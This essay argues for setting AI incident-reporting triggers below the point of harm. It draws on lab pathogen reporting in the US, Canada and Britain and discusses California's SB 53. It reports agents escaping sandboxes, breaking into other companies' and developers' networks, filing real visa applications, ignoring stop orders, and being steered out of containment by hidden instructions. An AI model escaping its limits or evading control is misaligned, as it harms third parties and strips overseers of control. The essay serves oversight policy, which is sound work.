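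Some failures go unnoticed unless somebody tests the sample or falls ill. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes a 2004 vaccine experiment in which researchers injected 50 mice with anthrax bacteria they believed were dead. When 49 of the mice quickly died, the researchers realised they had been working unprotected with live bacteria. The study also notes that routine blood tests have found past infections in laboratory workers that could not be linked to any known accident.

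GAO's count also depends heavily on what officials treat as one incident. From 2004 to 2015, an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent 575 shipments of anthrax bacteria to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world. Its staff wrongly believed they had killed the bacteria with radiation. GAO's list counts all of these shipments as a single incident, the same as one faulty batch at a private company.

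Even an accurate count of failures would not have given the failure rate, because nobody knows how many times laboratories inactivate pathogens. One failure in ten attempts is a much higher rate than one in several thousand. At one university, staff removed live bacteria from containment after a heating block failed to reach the right temperature. They had not tested the samples first because they had done the procedure "thousands of times" without trouble.

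The program has since fixed the most obvious problem. It published a definition of inactivation in early 2017 and added "inactivation failure" to its reporting form that November, according to an update on the recommendations in GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016). California could have the same problem, because SB 53 requires a short description of each incident but no standard list of causes. If officials sorted reports only by the act's four categories, they might miss some incidents that began with, for example, a faulty sandbox.

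### Broader rules in Canada and Britain

Canada requires reports about many more organisms. Any laboratory that works with pathogens in risk group 2 or above needs a licence and must report incidents to the Public Health Agency of Canada. Risk group 2 includes common bacteria such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, which often causes skin infections.

The Canadian definitions, set out in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, separate two kinds of incident. An exposure incident is one that infected or poisoned someone, or could have. Non-exposure incidents include the accidental production or release of a pathogen, missing or stolen samples, and shipments of certain high-risk agents that are more than 24 hours late, which is half the American waiting period.

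*Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 361 confirmed exposure incidents and 355 non-exposure incidents from 2016 to 2022. Of these 716 incidents, 25 involved a suspected or confirmed infection. If Canada had required reports only for suspected or confirmed infections, it would have received 3.5% of these reports, or 1.4% if a laboratory had to confirm the infection first.

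*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) lists 185 reports, including 71 confirmed exposure incidents that affected 132 people. One person had a confirmed infection and two had suspected infections. The organisms were *Staphylococcus aureus* and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Neither is a select agent, so none of these three cases would have been reported to the US select agent program, even though its rules do not require harm for an incident to be reportable.

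Canada also has a shorter list of agents that could be used as weapons. Only 18 of the 75 known pathogens and toxins involved in the 2024 exposures were on it. A rule limited to that list would have excluded about three quarters of the cases, so limiting the agents a rule covers can keep as many cases from regulators as requiring harm does.

The US select agent program reports that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) mentions a US researcher who died in 2009 after catching plague in the laboratory. The program does not count this death because the researcher had worked with a weakened strain that the select agent rules exclude.

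The same Canadian study gives a reason to keep harm in the definition alongside exposure. From 2016 to 2024, 36 people had a suspected or confirmed infection, or blood tests that pointed to one. In 11 of these cases, the laboratory could not say how the person had been exposed. If the laboratory had not noticed an accident, the infection may have been the first evidence that one had happened.

Britain's workplace reporting regulations also cover near misses. Under *Schedule 2 Dangerous Occurrences*, employers must report an accident if a biological agent that can make people seriously ill escaped or could have escaped. If a ventilation fault left a laboratory unable to contain a dangerous virus for an hour, the employer might have to report it even if no virus escaped. The Health and Safety Executive's *Incident reporting* guidance also calls for a local record of each such incident and an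 investigation of its causes.

Laboratories reported 82 incidents to the regulator's specialist unit from June 2015 to July 2017, or roughly 40 a year, according to The Independent's *Laboratory safety breaches ‘exposed scientists to potentially deadly diseases and infections’* (2018). The regulator decided that 40 needed no investigation. The reported incidents included a package of dengue virus posted by mistake, and students who studied live meningitis bacteria that they thought heat had killed. Two workers caught *Shigella* and salmonella.

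| Rule | Organisms covered | Events covered | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Listed agents and toxins | Theft, loss, exposure, escape past primary barriers | 282 in 2024 |
| Canada | Risk group 2 and above | Actual or possible infection; accidental possession, production or release; missing or stolen agents | 185 in 2024 |
| Britain | Agents likely to cause severe human illness | Actual or possible release or escape | About 40 a year, 2015–2017 |

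Britain has the widest test for near misses and the fewest reports. The three countries have different numbers of laboratories doing different work, so we cannot tell from the totals which has the safest laboratories or even which definition is broadest in practice. Rates per laboratory are not directly comparable either. Registered US laboratories reported 36 releases per 100 laboratories in 2024, while Canada had about seven confirmed exposures per 100 licences. But most Canadian licences are for less dangerous organisms, and the Canadian figure excludes exposures that officials ruled out after investigating.

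### More reports or more accidents

Reports often rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2010 the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory recorded six incidents in its highest-containment rooms, or 0.054% of entries. The next year the rate rose almost fivefold, to 0.261%. CIDRAP News explains that the laboratory had started recording pinholes and small tears in workers' outer gloves to find out which gloves were poor. Over the same period, possible exposures in those rooms fell from three to one.

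The growth in select agent reports probably has a similar cause. A report to Congress, which The Black Vault has archived, lists only 46 possible releases from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Henkel and colleagues attributed the later increase mainly to outreach and education, including guidance the program issued in early 2008. Other causes would not easily explain why annual reports rose from 16 to 269 while infections stayed rare.

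In Canada, confirmed exposures rose from 42 in 2017 to 93 in 2018 and then fell to 61. Balbontin and colleagues could not tell whether laboratories had more accidents or reported more of them. They have a clearer explanation for why laboratories cited human factors as a cause 13 times in 2017 but 53 times in 2018. The agency added examples of human error to its form in March 2018. Some of that increase came from the larger number of incidents, but human factors also rose from 13% to 22% of the causes cited.

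Canadian exposure incidents rose from 39 in 2022 to 71 in 2024. But laboratories are unlikely to miss or reclassify an infection, and the published totals imply that about eight people had a known or suspected infection in 2023 and 2024 together. That is four a year, the same average as from 2016 to 2022. This suggests that better reporting explains much of the rise in incidents, as Tran and colleagues think possible, though the numbers are too small to be certain.

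Canadian inspectors also compare a laboratory's internal records with what it reported. For workplace injuries in general, Britain can check employers' reports against a national survey of workers. In 2024/25, workers' answers implied 680,000 injuries, while employers reported 59,219 (HSE, 2025). The gap does not measure how many employers broke the law, because many injuries are too minor to report. But the survey gives officials a figure that does not depend on employers' decisions, and no comparable survey exists for AI incidents.

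A change in coverage can also make laboratories look safer. Three *Brucella* species left the select agent list in January 2025. In 2024, laboratories identified them in 240 of the 1,391 samples they reported to the CDC's part of the program. If reported releases fall in 2025, part of the drop will come from accidents that still happen but no longer count. Most of the 11 infections that Henkel and colleagues found would not be reportable today, because seven involved *Brucella* or *Coccidioides*, which has also left the list.

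### What is known about AI reports

The public record on SB 53 contains several incidents but no confirmed report. The Office of Emergency Services judged that the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify, and Anthropic decided the same about three incidents of its own. Anthropic at least knows how many test logs it searched to find them, but that number doesn't give a value for p because none of the three is known to have injured anyone.

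Even less is public about reports in Europe, where it is unclear whether OpenAI reported the July intrusion under Article 55. A low number of reports under Article 73 would mean little for now, because few systems, if any, are subject to it yet.

Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will produce a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first summary could still show basic facts, such as whether developers have used the reporting system and which of the four categories they chose.

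The office may be unable to publish much more than totals, because only a few companies train models above the threshold. If it disclosed that a loss of control during internal testing had injured a contractor, readers might quickly work out which company was responsible.

A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret. Suppose AI companies had either 20 or 200 containment failures in 2026, and that one in 1,000 such failures injures someone. If only failures that caused injury had to be reported, the chance of no reports would be 98% with 20 failures and 82% with 200. Someone who initially thought the two numbers equally likely would, after seeing no reports, put the chance of 20 failures at only about 54%. If every containment failure had to be reported, then with full detection and honest reporting the total would be the actual number, 20 or 200.

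SB 53's deception category does not require injury, so the law does slightly better than this example suggests. But a developer sends no report if it decides that an event did not demonstrate greater catastrophic risk, and the summary will not include the number of such decisions. It could include the number of reports from the public that officials reviewed and rejected, if the office chose to add it.

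A 2018 review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) arose from a concern that laboratories that had reported no thefts, losses or releases for several years might be underreporting, and might pose more of a risk than laboratories that reported regularly. An AI developer that runs thousands of agents and reports no incidents should raise the same concern.

Later summaries will allow comparisons between years, but an increase in reports could have several causes. Suppose California receives two reports for 2026 and ten for 2027. Developers may have improved their monitoring, the state may have explained the deception category more clearly, more companies may have crossed the computing threshold, or models may have become more dangerous. If the number of tasks given to agents also rose from 10 million to 100 million, the rate would have halved from 0.2 to 0.1 incidents per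 million tasks. SB 53 does not require developers to report how many tasks their agents carry out, so the state cannot calculate that rate from incident reports.

The attorney general must publish a separate yearly summary of whistleblower reports, also starting in January 2027. If employees described many serious failures in a year when their companies reported none, that would be some evidence that the definition, or how companies apply it, was keeping incidents from the Office of Emergency Services.

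## Where the reporting threshold should lie

The case for making companies report a failure before it hurts anyone depends on four claims:

1. Harmless failures tend to come before harmful ones and share their causes.
2. Regulators can act on reports of harmless failures.
3. Companies will not reliably volunteer those reports.
4. Reporting costs little.

The case needs all four. If companies already volunteered everything, for example, a legal duty would add nothing, however useful the reports were.

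### Whether harmless failures give warning

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had repeatedly submitted a real US government form when it was supposed to fill in a practice copy. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them. But the fault that let the model swap a practice site for a live one in May was apparently still there in August, and it would be dangerous in a model that was practising bank transfers.

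Small failures do not always predict large ones, though. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. But slips and cuts have different causes from explosions, so the injury rate did not measure the risk of an explosion. Similarly, counting the dates a chatbot gets wrong does not help us predict whether an agent will escape from a test.

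An incident definition should identify failures of the safeguards that would also have to fail for a disaster to happen. A requirement that harm occur does not do this, because it selects failures by their results rather than by which safeguards failed.

Suppose an agent can do serious damage only if its sandbox, its password controls and its monitoring all fail during the same task, and each fails independently in one task out of 100. In 10,000 tasks, about 294 would involve one failure and about three would involve two. The chance of all three failing together even once would be about 1%. If companies had to report only serious damage, the regulator would probably receive no reports.

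The regulator could also use reports of double failures to check whether the safeguards fail independently. If it received 30 such reports instead of the expected three, the safeguards would probably share a weakness, such as one password that opens everything. The risk of a disaster would then be much higher than the calculated one in a million per task.

Similar incidents can have different causes. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's models reached other organisations because an evaluator had left an internet connection open. Fixing one problem would not have prevented the other incident, so a report has to describe the cause as well as the escape. A weakness in one model may not carry over to its replacement a few months later, but the new model can still exploit a fault in the developer's own systems, such as an open connection or a badly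 stored password.

### Whether regulators could act

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, but officials and other companies could still use information about it. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). After the intrusion became public, developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

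The main objection to a low threshold is that an office receiving thousands of trivial reports may overlook a grave one. Suppose it receives 2,000 reports a year, five of them grave, and has time to investigate 100. If it chose at random, it would have a 77% chance of investigating none of the five. If a few sorting questions put four of the five among the first 100, it would miss only one. Under a harm condition, developers would not report any of the five until someone was hurt, so the office might miss them all.

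Much therefore depends on the reporting form. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed its cyber incident form in November to help analysts decide which reports to read first and spot attacks that might be linked, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the new form collects more detail, based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques.

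California has not yet decided how to sort incident information. A Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, published on 10 November, lists this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The report's advice to officials is not binding.

On an AI incident form, companies could report whether the AI agent reached a system outside the company, whether a copy is still running, and whether the agent ignored an order to stop. Officials could sort reports by these answers, which would be easier to compare than the severity ratings on the select agent form.

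There may also be fewer reports than the objection implies. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all of those incidents had been reportable and had happened in one year, the state would have received fewer than two reports a week from that company.

A more serious problem is that California's Office of Emergency Services has limited power to act on a report. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information stays in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. They want states to share reports with governors, legislators and, where national security is involved, the federal government. They also want regulators to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after an incident.

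### Whether companies would volunteer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed escapes this summer, although California's law did not require them to. Anthropic and Meta did so within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, which is far more than SB 53's short form requires. A legal duty could make companies less open if their lawyers treated the minimum as enough.

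Other disclosures were slower. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Even OpenAI's disclosure in July came five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

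A duty to report would not have prevented every delay. Anthropic's model sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October. Better monitoring would have saved much more time in this case than a reporting deadline.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much the companies have left out of the voluntary record. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than a less cooperative one. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage.

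OpenAI apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. That is a good argument for requiring a short notice first and the details later.

### The cost of a wider duty

The legal risk of reporting an incident is a bigger burden for developers than the paperwork, which costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. These details would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A developer that feared being sued or prosecuted might run fewer tests or keep poorer logs.

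Arnold and Llerena explain that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring a minimum amount of testing and monitoring.

They could also protect companies that report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage candid, early reports. American aviation has had such an arrangement for decades. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally does not impose a penalty. The protection excludes crimes and accidents.

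An AI version of this legal protection for reporting would need limits. Otherwise, a company could escape any penalty for a reckless test by reporting it. One solution is to bar the state from using the report itself as evidence but let it prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

Matching the reporting requirements to the incident would further reduce the burden of reporting. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when a full report would interfere with containing the incident, followed by a thorough account afterwards or when officials ask. They would also let companies anonymize and combine some reports. That would suit minor incidents but not a theft, because officials cannot help find stolen model weights without knowing whose they are.

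A law could let developers report minor events in a quarterly list, with one line for each. An event might count as minor if the developer ended it within 24 hours and can confirm that no copy of the weights left its control and that no agent entered a restricted system or changed anything outside its limits. All other events would require a brief notice within 72 hours, which is New York's deadline, and a fuller report later. GovAI would add an independent investigation for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

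The developer would still decide which events were minor, but unlike SB 53, the list would record those decisions. Officials could pick entries at random and ask for the logs.

### Proposals for a new trigger

Arnold and Llerena argued in July that reporting should depend on which events are most likely to change a government's or the public's understanding of risk. Their examples are events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrate failures of safety or security. They would include stolen models and loss of control even when no harm results.

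Developers would find this test hard to apply because they would have to guess what would surprise the government. It works better as a principle for the agency that writes the list, and Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have that power. They expect the list to change, since once-surprising events may become routine. Their article is commentary, and no legislature has adopted the test.

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The Next Web quotes the company as defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" might cover some near misses, but the definition leaves out an agent that attacks only its own developer. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance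 of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper published in October, that its agents also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. If they had compromised nothing else, the wording OpenAI proposed in August would not obviously have required a report.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and the legislature evidently did not adopt it. Four weeks later, Governor Newsom was still asking for advice on how to change the definition. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, required a state agency to recommend changes by 16 November. The recommendations had to include a definition of critical safety incidents that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not change the law, define loss of control or mention stolen weights, although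 the agency could recommend more than the order listed.

Newsom published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes to "expand safety incident reporting" but gives no wording for the new trigger. The recommendations would also require companies to have independently verified plans for containing a model and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which would give officials a way to act on an early report. The recommendations need legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

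Federal agencies have published a more exact definition, though only as voluntary guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's term for AI. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that undermine the rules or safeguards its operator set up to keep it on task or under human control. The actions count whether or not they affect anyone outside the company. They do not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed them, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads.

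The guidance also defines an "SI control near-miss", an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This differs from the usual idea of a near miss as a failure that could have caused harm. An agent that copies itself to an outside server has caused a control incident, even if it does nothing harmful there. The event is a control near-miss if the agent finds an open route to the server but does not use it.

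In definitions published in 2024, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, classes an event as an AI incident if it leads to harm, such as injury or damage to property, and as an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to an incident. The harmless copy on the server would therefore be a hazard. The definitions help governments to classify events consistently but do not oblige any company to report. A law that copied them could cover hazards as well as incidents, but "could plausibly lead to" would cover a very large number of events unless the law also specified which kinds of failure count.

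The table applies four of the proposals to the same events.

| Event | Arnold and Llerena | OpenAI's request | Newsom's order | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies weights and nobody is hurt | Yes | No, unless the definition covers human thieves | No | Not a control incident, because no agent was involved |
| Agents break into another company and read its files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
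| Agents take over part of their developer's own network | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| A model files real visa applications instead of practice ones | Probably | No, unless it bypasses security and compromises confidential data | Depends on the definition of loss of control | Probably |
| An attacker's hidden instructions lead an agent out of its sandbox | Yes, as a security failure | Only if it could compromise a third party's data | Depends on the definition of loss of control | Not a control incident, because an attacker directed it |

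All four proposals concern advanced models, but Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should extend further. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. A law on frontier models would not cover a worm built on a model below the law's computing threshold, even if it required reports of more kinds of incidents.

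*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI. It came out on the same day as Newsom's recommendations. The committee has no power to impose a reporting duty itself.

### Federal rules and commitments

No US federal law clearly requires AI companies to report escapes, as Fischer and Presta found at the end of November. The White House's AI task force announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but this announcement is not a regulation. According to Hoefer, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

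In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of controls and audits. The October guidance recommends ten practices, including notifying the government. A more developed system may take time, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

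The closest thing to a binding federal rule is one planned under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which covers cyberattacks in general. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule missed its statutory deadline and was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, Mascellino reports. Most reports would come from victims. If an AI agent broke into a power company, the company would have to report the attack, but the agent's developer probably would not.

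A federal standard could also change which reports California receives. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Developers could then follow the federal standard instead of the state's. The federal document does not have to require reports to California, so the state might receive fewer reports even if a wider federal trigger brought more to the federal government.

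### A sample trigger for stolen weights

A trigger for stolen weights could borrow the select agent rules' treatment of theft and loss:

> A developer must report if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that a tenth or more of a frontier model's weights has been copied without authorization to a place outside the developer's control. This applies whether a person or a model copied the weights, and whether they were copied in one copy or several. The developer must also report if it cannot account for a device holding that much. The duty applies even if nobody is hurt and the developer recovers the copy. It does not apply to weights the developer has already published.

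The one-tenth limit is arbitrary, but a developer can measure it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so the duty to report would begin at 100 gigabytes. An engineer who took home a 5-gigabyte sample to find a fault would not trigger a report. Pieces taken separately count together, so a thief who took the whole model in 20 pieces would trigger one.

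None of the following events has injured anyone, so SB 53's category for model weights doesn't cover them. "Notice" means a brief report within 72 hours, and "list" means a one-line entry in the quarterly list.

| Event | Under the sample trigger |
|---|---|
| An intruder copies a complete unreleased model | Notice |
| An engineer keeps a full copy on a drive at home | Notice |
| A drive holding the weights disappears on its way to another data centre | Notice |
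| The drive turns up at the wrong loading dock the next morning with its seal intact | List |
| A backup program sends the weights to an unapproved cloud account, and staff delete them within an hour, before anyone opens them | List |
| An employee opens the wrong folder but copies nothing | No report |
| An intruder alters the weights but does not copy them | No report |

The misdelivered drive and the backup error are the kind of trivial events that critics of a wide duty have in mind. Requiring proof that an outsider had obtained the weights could exclude these events, but it would also exclude many real thefts, because a developer often cannot tell who has a missing copy. Recording a few harmless errors seems reasonable if it means real thefts are reported too. Omitting the altered weights is more serious, and covering them would require a separate trigger, which could apply when the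 file's digital fingerprint changes and no authorized person can explain why.

### A sample trigger for an agent that leaves its limits

For agents, the boundary has to come from the developer's own records:

> A developer must report if, while it is training, testing or using a frontier model, an agent built on that model gains access to a computer, account or network outside the limits the developer recorded before the task. It must also report if an agent keeps working for more than a minute after an authorized person orders it to stop, or if containment or logging fails in a way that makes it reasonable to expect that either event occurred. If the developer recorded no limits, the agent's limits are the machines the developer assigned to the task. An agent has not left its limits if it stays inside a stronger enclosure built to hold it.

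This wording does not mention deception, intention or catastrophic risk, so the developer's lawyers would have less to argue about. Unlike the federal definition of a control incident, it covers an agent that an attacker has tricked. An escaped agent is outside its limits whether or not hidden instructions caused the escape, and a developer may need weeks to establish whether they did.

| Event | SB 53 today | Under the sample trigger |
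|---|---|---|
| Agents break out of a test and enter another company's systems | State officials decided that the Hugging Face case did not qualify | Notice |
| Agents openly obtain administrator access to their developer's network, beyond their limits | No | Notice |
| A model files visa applications on a live site outside its limits | No | Notice |
| A sandbox fails for an hour, and the logs that would show whether the agent left are missing | No | Notice |
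| An approved website redirects an agent to a harmless public page outside its limits | No | List |
| An agent takes 90 seconds to stop because the connection is slow | No | List |
| An agent tries 10,000 passwords and none of them works | No | No report |
| A customer's agent exceeds its permissions without hurting anyone | No | No report |

Leaving out the failed password attempts would lose information, but a developer could report a yearly count of them without describing each one. Covering the customer's agent would require the customer to report as well.

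Redirects and slow connections could add many lines to the quarterly lists. If a developer ran 10 million tasks a year and one in 10,000 involved a trivial crossing, the lists would contain 1,000 lines a year, which a small office could manage. If the rate were one in 100, there would be 100,000. The developer should therefore be allowed to combine events with the same cause, so that a redirect affecting 40,000 tasks takes one line that states the number affected. If each list also gave the total number of tasks run, officials could calculate how often agents left their limits and whether the rate was rising.
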